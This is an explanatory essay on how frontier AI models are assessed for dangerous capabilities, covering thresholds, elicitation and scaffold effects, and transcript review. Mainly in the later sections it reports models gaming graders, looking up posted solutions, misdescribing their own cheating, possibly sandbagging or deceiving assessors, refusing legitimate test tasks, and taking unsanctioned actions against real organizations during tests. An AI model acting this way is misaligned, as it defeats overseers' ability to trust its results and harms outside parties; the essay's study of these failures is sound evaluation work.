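# Human judgment in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and whether AI systems can take it over

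## What a capability assessment involves and where judgment enters

In a dangerous-capability assessment, evaluators test whether an AI model could contribute to catastrophic harm and draw a conclusion on which later decisions depend. Developers assess their most capable models, called frontier models, at several points. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a safety review before each new stage, as a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and then to release. Developers need these assessments because a model's abilities emerge from training instead of being programmed one at a time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that developers can learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to show this.

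Most assessments concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, or the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all three, and counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons, automated research, and AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic includes automated research because sufficiently fast AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. OpenAI includes it because the people overseeing the work might no longer be able to keep up.

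Developers do most of this testing themselves. The fullest account of their common practice is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. Most developers keep the assessment team separate from the teams that build the model, and they may hire domain experts or red-teamers, who deliberately misuse a system to find out what it will do. Outside evaluators can also examine a developer's safety claims using different methods from the developer's, a role the Forum discusses in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Anthropic also wants outsiders to review its published risk reports, but calls this an experiment because there are no established organizations or procedures for it.

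### The sequence of steps

The steps of an assessment are building a threat model, setting a threshold, designing tests, eliciting the model's capabilities, running and grading the tests, interpreting the results, making a recommendation, and reaching a decision. In practice, teams move back and forth among these steps. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the early ones with a cybersecurity example. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

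A threat model describes who might use an AI model to cause harm, and how. In the example, the official considers only insiders, meaning developers already employed by the infrastructure operators, and only attacks within the official's own jurisdiction over the coming year. Insiders can already program and already know the target, so an AI model that helps with either adds little. They may lack the skill to move from one machine to others across a network, so the assessors test the model for that skill. No written rule required the official to exclude outsiders. If the official had included them, the assessors would also have had reason to test how well the model can scout a target from outside.

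The next part of an assessment is the capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help toward making known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At "Critical", where for instance an expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it requires them during development as well. These definitions come from the 2025 text, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 was being revised. Some thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research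 scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. But these documents also rely heavily on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", which take judgment to apply.

Experts disagree about how precise a threshold should be. Gekker and colleagues want experts who look at the results to agree on whether the model has crossed the line, and want any disagreement to happen during design. Their example puts the line at code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. This makes the later comparison easy but moves the judgment to the earlier step of choosing the figure, and the example gives no reason for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It says that it cannot yet specify in detail which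 evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks for a strong argument instead. It acknowledges the drawback that one organization's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The company's change log gives some support to its caution about fixing things early. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July, each time to track the intended threat more closely.

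Assessors can't ask a model to help release a pathogen and wait for the outcome, so they design proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a range of methods. The least demanding takes days and compares a new model's scores on standard tests with those of an earlier model already judged safe. It stops working once the tests are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish levels of ability. A more demanding method checks whether the model removes a bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, that experts believe now keeps novices from building a weapon. The most realistic method simulates a large part of the attack. Novices attempt a safe version of the core steps, some with the model and some with only ordinary resources. The difference in their success is the model's uplift, or how much better people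 do at a task with the model than without it. Statistical practice supplies rules for control groups, sample size and randomization in such a trial, but they don't settle whether the simulated steps resemble the real ones closely enough, or whether a given model warrants the expense.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that answers a plain question badly may do much better with a well-built prompt, more computation, further training, or a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability a capable user could get from the same model. The Forum advises assessors to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve. Assessors still have to estimate an adversary's patience and budget,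 and decide when to stop.

Running and grading the tests comes closest to following rules. The assessors fix the number of attempts and the scoring method, and software keeps a transcript of everything the model writes and does in each attempt. A program, a human expert, or an AI judge (an AI system that grades another system's output or conduct) then grades the result against the scoring rule. Even so, the rule can produce a misleading score. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging task that scored a system on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, returned nothing, and earned a nearly perfect score. Assessors worry more about scores that are too low, because a model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or recognize that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness).

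Interpretation means deciding what the scores imply about the threshold. Developers usually hope for a rule-out, the conclusion that the model is below the threshold. Saying that one "cannot rule out" a capability means only that the evidence does not support a rule-out, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model has the capability. For example, Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the "yellow zone" of its risk scale for biology and chemistry, and added that any further claim would need more detailed threat modeling. The Forum counts translating test scores into real-world risk among the hardest parts of the work, and reports no agreed method for estimating risk even from the results of full simulations.

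The last steps are a recommendation and a decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management accepts or rejects the advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination. The companies' documents specify who decides but contain much less guidance on what to conclude from mixed evidence. Anthropic lists "making judgment calls" on how to interpret and apply the policy among the designated officer's duties.

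### Measurements and judgment calls

A judgment call is a decision that the evidence and the written rules leave open, so competent assessors could reasonably differ. A measurement leaves no room for such disagreement once its procedure is fixed. Suppose the assessors in the cybersecurity example run the model 200 times and count 24 attempts in which its code spreads through the network and does damage. That is 12%, which is above the 10% line. A second team with the same transcripts and the same definition of damage should also count 24, and any difference would be a counting error.

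OpenAI first concluded that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more evidence and further evaluations, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), "We now believe" that the model meets it. Under the 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach that level is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A test can establish how many systems the model broke into, but two careful readers of the same results could disagree, without either making a mistake, about whether that number is "many" and whether the systems were hardened enough to represent the ones that matter.

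Measurement and judgment are harder to separate than these examples suggest, because every measurement depends on choices made in designing it. The count of 24 is beyond dispute, but it applies only to insiders, one kind of attack and one scaffold. Someone who doubts the threat model has no reason to be reassured or alarmed by the count.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Because the score depends on so many earlier choices, one proposal is to make developers write them down. Barnett and Thiergart examine an inference that usually goes unstated: evaluators could not get the model to do the proxy tasks, so it probably lacks the dangerous ability, so it is safe to deploy. They argue that this inference holds only if several assumptions are true, and that regulation should require developers to list and defend them.

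Concluding that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability requires three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators considered all the relevant routes to harm. The second is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model must be able to succeed at the proxy in order to succeed at the dangerous task. If the model could do the dangerous task some other way, its failure at the proxy shows very little. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this weakness in bottleneck tests, where a model that fails at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. The third assumption is that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities adequately.

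Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, and then argue that no user is likely to do better. Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful when the danger is a model acting on its own. The model might find routes to harm that no human would, and evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its ability without a human attacker to compare it with. Forecasts about future models need more assumptions still, such as that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. They say nobody can currently justify that assumption robustly.

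Under their proposal, developers would publish the list and its justifications, except where publication would alert malicious actors, and third-party experts would review them. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. The proponents hold that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who applied the proposal strictly would halt a good deal of frontier development now. Readers who reject that outcome will want a weaker version, and developers already have some available. The Forum mentions reports that explain why a given score does or does not count as removing a bottleneck. It also mentions preregistration, in which a team commits to its methods and scoring before the test, though it warns that teams often discover a test's flaws only while running it.

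Even the strict form of the proposal requires judgment, because competent reviewers could disagree about what counts as "adequately justified". But it makes that judgment visible to outsiders, who cannot contest an assumption that the developer never stated. The same applies to a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), which reviewers can check only to the extent that its premises are written down.

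### Two grounds for keeping a person in the decision

Someone who wants people to keep control of assessments can still accept that machines run the tests, thousands of times if necessary, and grade most of the results. That leaves three decisions: whether the assessors pushed the model hard enough, how an unclear result compares with the threshold, and what to recommend. Rules don't fully settle any of these, and a mistake in either direction does harm. A missed capability may expose the public to a catastrophe, while a false alarm withholds a useful model and, as Gekker and colleagues note, can weaken trust in the tests when a real danger comes along. Experience corrects such mistakes slowly, because a wrong rule-out may go unnoticed until someone exploits the capability. On this view, these decisions should therefore stay with a person who can make them well and will have to answer for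 them. Delegating them, meaning letting an AI system make a judgment that people then act on without redoing it, would give up both that person's skill and their accountability.

That conclusion rests on two grounds. The first is competence, because AI systems are not good enough at these judgments, or nobody can yet tell whether they are. The concern covers deception as well as ordinary error. Anthropic warns that once AI systems can automate research, they might also produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while being very capable of deceiving people and obscuring evidence, and that assessors would then have to treat key evidence as possibly manipulated. An AI system that judges its own successor might have a stake in the verdict, if it has aims of its own.

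The accountability ground concerns who has the standing to decide. People are accountable for a decision if they must explain it and can face consequences for making it badly. The Frontier Model Forum says that the people who decide on an assessment should have clear accountability for the outcome and enough authority to stop a deployment or a training run, and that they should formally accept any remaining risk. It reasons that when responsibility is spread across many teams, nobody ends up holding it. The Forum also suggests that developers separate those who conduct an assessment from those who decide on it, so the expertise and the liability may already belong to different people. For example, an executive can sign for a conclusion that she has no means of checking, while the engineer who could have checked it may have no power to refuse.

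Either ground can fail without the other failing. If careful trials showed that AI systems read ambiguous results more reliably than any panel of experts, the competence ground would no longer hold, but their accuracy would not make the systems liable to dismissal or prosecution. If a legislature made a named executive liable for every conclusion an AI system reached in her company's assessments, someone would answer for the decision, but a system that misread the evidence before the law passed would still misread it.

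## Deciding whether the model was pushed hard enough

A rule-out is wrong if a user with better tools or more patience could have made the model succeed where the assessors failed, even if the assessors ran and graded every test correctly. Someone therefore has to judge how large this elicitation gap is likely to be. The assessors can't measure it directly, because they would need the better elicitation methods they haven't found. But they can work in an order that lets another person see how far they got and why they stopped.

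### The procedure

The assessors first choose the user they mean to match. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at applying elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing prompts and checking answers, and the computing power they can afford. They also differ in how long they will keep trying. The insider in the earlier cybersecurity example might have a paid subscription to the model, $5,000 and six months of free evenings. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model) could hire specialists and train it further. The same model might therefore exceed the threshold when the intelligence service uses it but not when the insider does.

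Next they list the techniques this user could apply. AISI's list includes prompts that encourage a model to plan or break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or internet access, generating many answers and picking the best, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticize one another's work. Further training belongs on the insider's list only if the developer publishes the weights or sells a service for customizing the model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, advises assessors with several versions of a model or scaffold to use whichever performs best, and to justify their selection if they run only some.

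The assessors then spend a stated amount of effort on each technique, counted in engineer-weeks and computing costs. They spend much of the time reading transcripts and fixing what went wrong. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and does not reflect a real limit on the model, such as when the model writes the right command in a format that the scaffold cannot read. If the model keeps misunderstanding how the target network fits together, and nobody can think of an obvious fix, the limit is probably real. Telling the difference takes judgment, and METR warns that assessors can overestimate the model by excusing a real limit as spurious, or underestimate it by treating a spurious failure as real. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do this amount of elicitation within a month.

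Assessors can overestimate a model's abilities if they practice on the test tasks. If they try forty prompts on those tasks and report the best result, part of that result is luck, and the prompt may do worse on new tasks. When METR measured the effect of its own elicitation work, it used tasks that had played no part in developing its scaffold.

As they work, the assessors plot the best score so far against the total effort spent. If the curve is still climbing steeply when the budget runs out, they stopped too soon. A flat curve is some evidence that more effort with these techniques would not raise the score much. If the score crosses the threshold, they can stop, because more effort would not undo the result. They need the long search only to rule out a dangerous capability, and in that case they finish by adding a margin for techniques that somebody may discover after release.

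### Why there is no fixed stopping point

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define elicitation as finding the score that a model could probably reach with about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor" would carry out. They acknowledge that there will always be some way to improve the score, so there is no clear point at which to stop, and they leave the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

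*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities because no principled method shows whether elicitation has reached the best possible result. This is correct about absolute limits, but a release decision usually requires only an estimate of what certain people could do with the model over a certain period. Evidence can support or undermine such an estimate without proving it.

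Statistics can settle the narrower question of how many times to repeat a test with the same setup. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, assessors who run the test 100 times have about a 37% chance of seeing no success, yet a patient attacker could still rely on that 1%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore presents software that stops testing early when a score is stable, but requires much more certainty when the success rate appears to be below 1%. By default, it treats the uncertainty in these low scores as five times wider than it is. With this rule, assessors can tell when they have measured one setup well enough, but they learn nothing about setups they have not tried.

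Shah and colleagues mention one conservative answer, putting in more effort than the threat actor would. They weight effort by quality, so presumably an expert's hour counts for more than a beginner's. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. Whether they are right depends on the actor. The rule is easy to follow for the insider with his free evenings, because the developer's engineers know the model far better than he does and should outdo him within a few weeks. To follow it for the intelligence service, a company would have to put more effort into every model it assessed than a state research program would. It would also risk false alarms, since it might find abilities that no real attacker would have managed to draw out.

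In another respect, the rule may be too weak, because it compares the assessors with one actor at a time, while the users of a released model all experiment at once and share what they find. The insider may be able to download a good scaffold instead of inventing one. Barnett and Thiergart also pointed out that if the worry is that a model might act on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo. Assessors in that position often train the model on examples of people doing the task, hoping to bring out whatever ability it has. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the assumptions behind this practice, gives some mundane reasons it can fail. The model may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people, or it may need more examples than the assessors have.

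A more practical version of the rule is to give testers more advantages than the actor has, rather than more hours. Shah and colleagues already recommend this for teams that attack a model's safeguards. These teams may get full knowledge of the safeguards, or a weakened version of them, to make up for a real attacker's greater persistence. In elicitation, the equivalent advantages are the version without safety training that Barnett and Thiergart mention, plenty of computation, and the developer's own best scaffold. These can make up for much of an attacker's persistence, but nobody has established how much each one offsets.

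### How much elicitation changes scores

How hard testers push a model matters because better elicitation sometimes raises scores by far more than two or three points. According to Shah and colleagues, Project Naptime, a 2024 scaffold for finding software flaws, improved results on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Most of the gain came from giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps.

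A recent and unusually clear example of how much a score can depend on the harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark does not test for dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize, which runs it, published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got the lower score with its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It got the higher score with its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. It ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

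| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did much better with the other harness, even with no reasoning effort. An assessor with only the Standard harness would have seen the score rise from 54.8% to 59.3% and then to 62.7% over the top three settings, and could naturally have concluded that the model was approaching its limit. Money does not explain the difference between the harnesses, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it compares models from different companies on equal terms. But an assessor of dangerous capabilities should use the higher score, provided that the relevant user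 could get the same features.

OpenAI had already discovered the problem in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its staff were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games scored only 7.8%. When they read through its attempts, they found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

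OpenAI's staff investigated the low score because it was embarrassing. When a low score in a dangerous-capability assessment means that a company can release its model without further safeguards, its staff have an incentive to accept the score rather than investigate it.

One benchmark's results could be a fluke, so a study designed to compare scaffolds is useful. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and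 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold changed the score by only 4 to 6 points.

Starace had predicted, before collecting any data, that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The results for Anthropic's models on the harder questions went against this, with a gap of 26 points for the smallest model, 22 for the middle one and 28 for the largest. The study has weaknesses. The simple loop came with a different set of tools, which may account for part of the 28 points. Starace, working alone on a limited budget, also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. And the 28 leaves out attempts affected by a software fault; counting those as failures reduces it to 14. Even 14 points is enough to change a verdict near a threshold. The variation between models is harder for an assessor to handle, because there is no standard correction and a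 gap measured on one model can't be assumed for the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has agreed to add safeguards if its model can solve 50% of tasks of a certain kind. Assessors test it on 200 such tasks, and after 1, 2, 4 and 8 engineer-weeks of elicitation it solves 20%, 31%, 37% and 40% of them. The three doublings of effort added 11, 6 and 3 points, so each gain is about half the one before. If that continues, a user who put in 16 engineer-weeks would gain another 1.5 points and reach only 41.5%. Further doublings would add 0.75 points, then even less, so the score would level off near 43%, which is 7 points below the level that triggers safeguards.

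The 200 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that matter, and the resulting sampling error weakens the case for reporting a rule-out. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3.5 percentage points for *p* = 0.43 and *n* = 200. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction. The limit could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 50%, and the top of that range is almost at the trigger. Four times as many tasks would halve the margin to about 3.5 points either way.

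Even this is too generous, because it treats 43% as a measurement when it is a forecast from three small gains. Suppose the model had solved three more of the 200 tasks in the last round, for a score of 41.5%. The last gain would then be 4.5 points, three-quarters of the one before it. If each later gain were also three-quarters of the previous one, they would add another 13.5 points, and the forecast limit would be 55%, on the other side of the trigger.

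Suppose the forecast was sound, but a month after release somebody publishes a new scaffold with which the model solves 55% of the tasks. The assessors read their curve correctly, but it only showed what more work on *their* techniques would yield, and work on the new scaffold would follow a different curve.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found a very similar pattern in a real test, using the model's working time instead of engineer-weeks. They gave two models up to 2,000 turns to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and scored them on how many of 16 steps they achieved. Without prompting to continue, a model usually gave up long before its turns ran out. When the researchers told it to carry on, it made further progress, but the gains soon shrank. One model gained an average of 1.57 steps between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501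 and 600. The researchers then changed how the software handled the model's memory, so that it restarted the model from a summary whenever the model began giving up repeatedly. The summary recorded any claim that a goal was impossible as unproven. Across 21 tasks, the other model achieved 32.4% of the steps when it could stop whenever it chose, 53.3% when told to carry on, and 67.0% with the new method.

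So the assessors in the example should not report a rule-out at 40%. A ninth week of refining the same prompts would teach them little, since they can already predict the result from the curve. They would learn more by trying a different kind of technique or adding tasks. If they have no time for either, "cannot rule out" is the accurate conclusion.

### Adding a margin for later techniques

Since new techniques will appear, a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability should hold even if the model turns out somewhat more capable than the tests showed. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires any argument that a system is safe because it lacks an ability to show that it lacks it by a large margin. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would pass easily. For a more capable model, it is hard to rule out that a better scaffold will make it dangerous after release.

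Researchers have tried to estimate the size of the margin by comparing the improvement from a technique with the improvement from more training compute, the computation used to train a model. Eli and Joel use a measure called compute-equivalent gain in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. If a new scaffold improves a model as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. AISI cites research that finds elicitation techniques are equivalent to between 5 and 20 times the training compute.

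In the example, suppose the developer knows from its earlier models that each doubling of training compute adds about 4 points on these tasks. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, or 9 points, which would raise the model's score from 40% to 49%. A twentyfold gain is 4.3 doublings, or 17 points, which would raise it to 57%. The assessors already achieved some of that gain in their eight weeks, so adding all of it counts part of it twice, and nobody can say exactly how much. Eli and Joel say their write-up contains a lot of guesswork, and METR, which did similar research, says its estimates are very approximate. The calculation still shows that a margin of 7 points is small compared with gains that researchers have already seen.

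The required margin should also depend on whether the developer can still control the model after release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it again every few months and add safeguards if a new technique makes it more dangerous. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, so its margin has to cover every technique that anyone will find for as long as people use the model. In either case, the argument will get harder to make as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates the argument's prospects as weak for systems able to automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

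Companies say little in their published frameworks about how they would settle any of this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks, partly on how well each company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match real threat actors. OpenAI received 90% for describing several strategies with some expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft received 75% because they recognized the need to match realistic attackers but gave no quantities. Five companies received zero. Companies scored lower on explaining how later improvements, such as new scaffolds or further training, would affect an assessment. Anthropic and Microsoft did best with 50%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Microsoft earned its score by promising to retest its models at least every six months to account for such improvements.

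These grades are for written commitments, and a company could elicit capabilities more or less thoroughly than it promises. Some of the texts are also out of date. But until a particular model's results appear, outsiders have little other evidence of how hard a company intends to push its models.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can find many signs of weak elicitation in the transcripts of a finished assessment. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online checklist for judging AI companies' tests, recommends reading them to see how common spurious failures are. The reviewer can look for commands that the scaffold rejected for their format, conversations that lost their early history, and runs that ended with most of the budget unused. A model's statement that a task is impossible deserves little weight. When the two models that Kang and colleagues tested judged a step impossible,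 one went on to achieve it in the same run in 11% of cases and the other in 14%. Refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging also lower scores and need separate checks.

Another sign is a score that doesn't match the same model's performance on comparable work, which led OpenAI to suspect the ARC-AGI-3 harness. A small repair may also have raised the score sharply just before the work ended, which suggests that other repairs would have helped too. The team may have used only one scaffold, or a simpler one than the developer gives its customers. A reviewer should also ask when the team decided to stop. If it chose the stopping point after seeing a score well below the threshold, the curve may look flat partly because of where the team stopped.

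A reviewer can check these things only if the report discloses enough, and published evaluations often omit the basics. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full text gave the date of the test. Among those on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was on. The audit did not cover developers' own risk reports, which may disclose more. Such omissions matter even for readers who follow the field closely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening lines, and many outlets compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site TNW, which had made the same comparison, explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses.

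Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. A report that judges elicitation should at least name the user the assessors tried to match and state that user's assumed skill, money and time. It should give the exact version of the model, the harness and its settings, the reasoning effort, and the number of attempts at each task. It should list every technique the team tried, including those that did not help (as AISI's researchers do in their internal reports), and the effort spent on each. It should also give the scores at each stage of the work, the rule for stopping and the date the team adopted it, and the size of the margin and the reason for it.

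A reviewer who has the harness, the tasks and some transcripts can also test this directly by spending a week trying to beat the score. Starace suggests that running even one alternative scaffold takes little effort and can show whether a result is fragile. If an outsider adds ten points in a week to what the developer's team achieved in eight weeks, the team stopped too early. If the outsider adds nothing, the case for ruling out the capability is stronger, though only for users who would try much the same things.

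## Checking that the results measure what they seem to measure

Even when assessors try hard to get a model's best performance, its score can be misleading, because the scoring program records only whether each attempt passed. A model may pass a hacking task by finding the answer on a website, or fail because the assessors forgot to install a program it needed or because it refused to attempt the task. Usually the only way to find out why an attempt passed or failed is to read the transcript.

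### Scores that are too high

In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of a search through transcripts of its own past evaluations. Some models had used information they would not have in the situation the test imitates, which CAISI calls solution contamination. One example involved Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions in which the player must find a secret string called a flag. Contestants had posted their solutions online, and CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 using them to solve a puzzle and one of o3 doing so. Other models had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, which CAISI calls grader gaming. One task required GPT-4o to bring down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. The model instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this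 as a success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test exists to predict what a model will do elsewhere. Assessors therefore have to ask whether the same route would work there, even when the model achieved the test's goal, as it did when the server went down. Looking up a posted solution would not work against a company whose weaknesses nobody has written up. Flooding works on some real servers, but it shows nothing about a model's skill at exploiting software flaws. CAISI therefore calls a solution cheating if it departs from what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

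AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. According to The Decoder, the rates in 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its detection method misses some cases, and it saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. But most attempts don't raise the score. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried guessing flags on Cybench, and none guessed right. Assessors therefore need to know how much of the cheating occurred in runs that passed.

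Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

### Scores that are too low

An AISI team found a large error in the other direction when it examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these refusals in the tool for submitting answers, and the scoring program counted them as wrong answers. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

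Other models refused less openly. They made a first attempt, then said the task was impossible, asked for help, or wrote instructions for the user to follow. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the team had set it to "high".

Problems with tools and grading can also distort results. Kirgis and colleagues cite findings that errors in using tools account for more than half of failures on some benchmarks, and that supplying a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%. They also mention a scoring bug in one of METR's task suites that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

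Sometimes the task itself is impossible. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed a benchmark in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers measured how often a model would solve a task five times out of five. The average across 13 models was 20.8% on the full set, and 40.0% after they excluded the faulty tasks.

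The score doubled because removing the faulty tasks halved the denominator. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10, so almost all the successes were already on the sound tasks. This supports a narrower claim than that of the researchers, who describe the increase as uncovering ability that the benchmark had hidden. Nobody knows how many of the other 25 tasks the models would solve if someone repaired them. The researchers also began their search with tasks that nearly every model failed, which made them more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

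### The review procedure

**Sampling.** Few teams can read every transcript. If each of AISI's 6,390 transcripts ran to 10,000 words, as many did, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about two years of full-time work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from AISI, CAISI and METR, recommends deliberately choosing many of the transcripts to read. Good candidates are suspiciously short successes, runs that hit a length limit, tasks whose results varied across attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

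Assessors should also draw some transcripts at random, because they can't tell from a deliberate selection how common a problem is. Finding no cheating in 100 random transcripts still doesn't exclude a rate of 3%. Assessors who expect to conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability should concentrate on the failed runs, because false failures could overturn that conclusion. If the score is above the threshold, they should concentrate on the passes.

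Assessors have to judge both how much to read and what to look for. AISI's team considered defining an "issue" in a transcript either as anything that affects the claims assessors can make about the model's ability, which depends on the threat model, or as a spurious failure in METR's sense.

Assessors should start reading transcripts while the tests are still running. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real organizations during tests. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. AISI caught an incident in July 2026 because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It then found that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and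 organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Reviewers should therefore ask for network records as well as transcripts.

**Classifying.** Next the assessors label each failure and each doubtful success according to written definitions. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues distinguish a model that makes a real attempt at the task, one that objects but still makes progress, one that avoids the task without saying so, and one that never attempts it. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed clear refusals that used other words. They think one careful reader is enough when the label is clear-cut, but they want several when it is a matter of opinion, ideally ones who don't know what result the researchers expect.

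Whoever labels a run as cheating needs the exact instructions the model received, because the instructions may be at fault. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up solutions to Cybench tasks. On another benchmark, it had forbidden models to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, even though it considered downloading and inspecting the software's source code reasonable.

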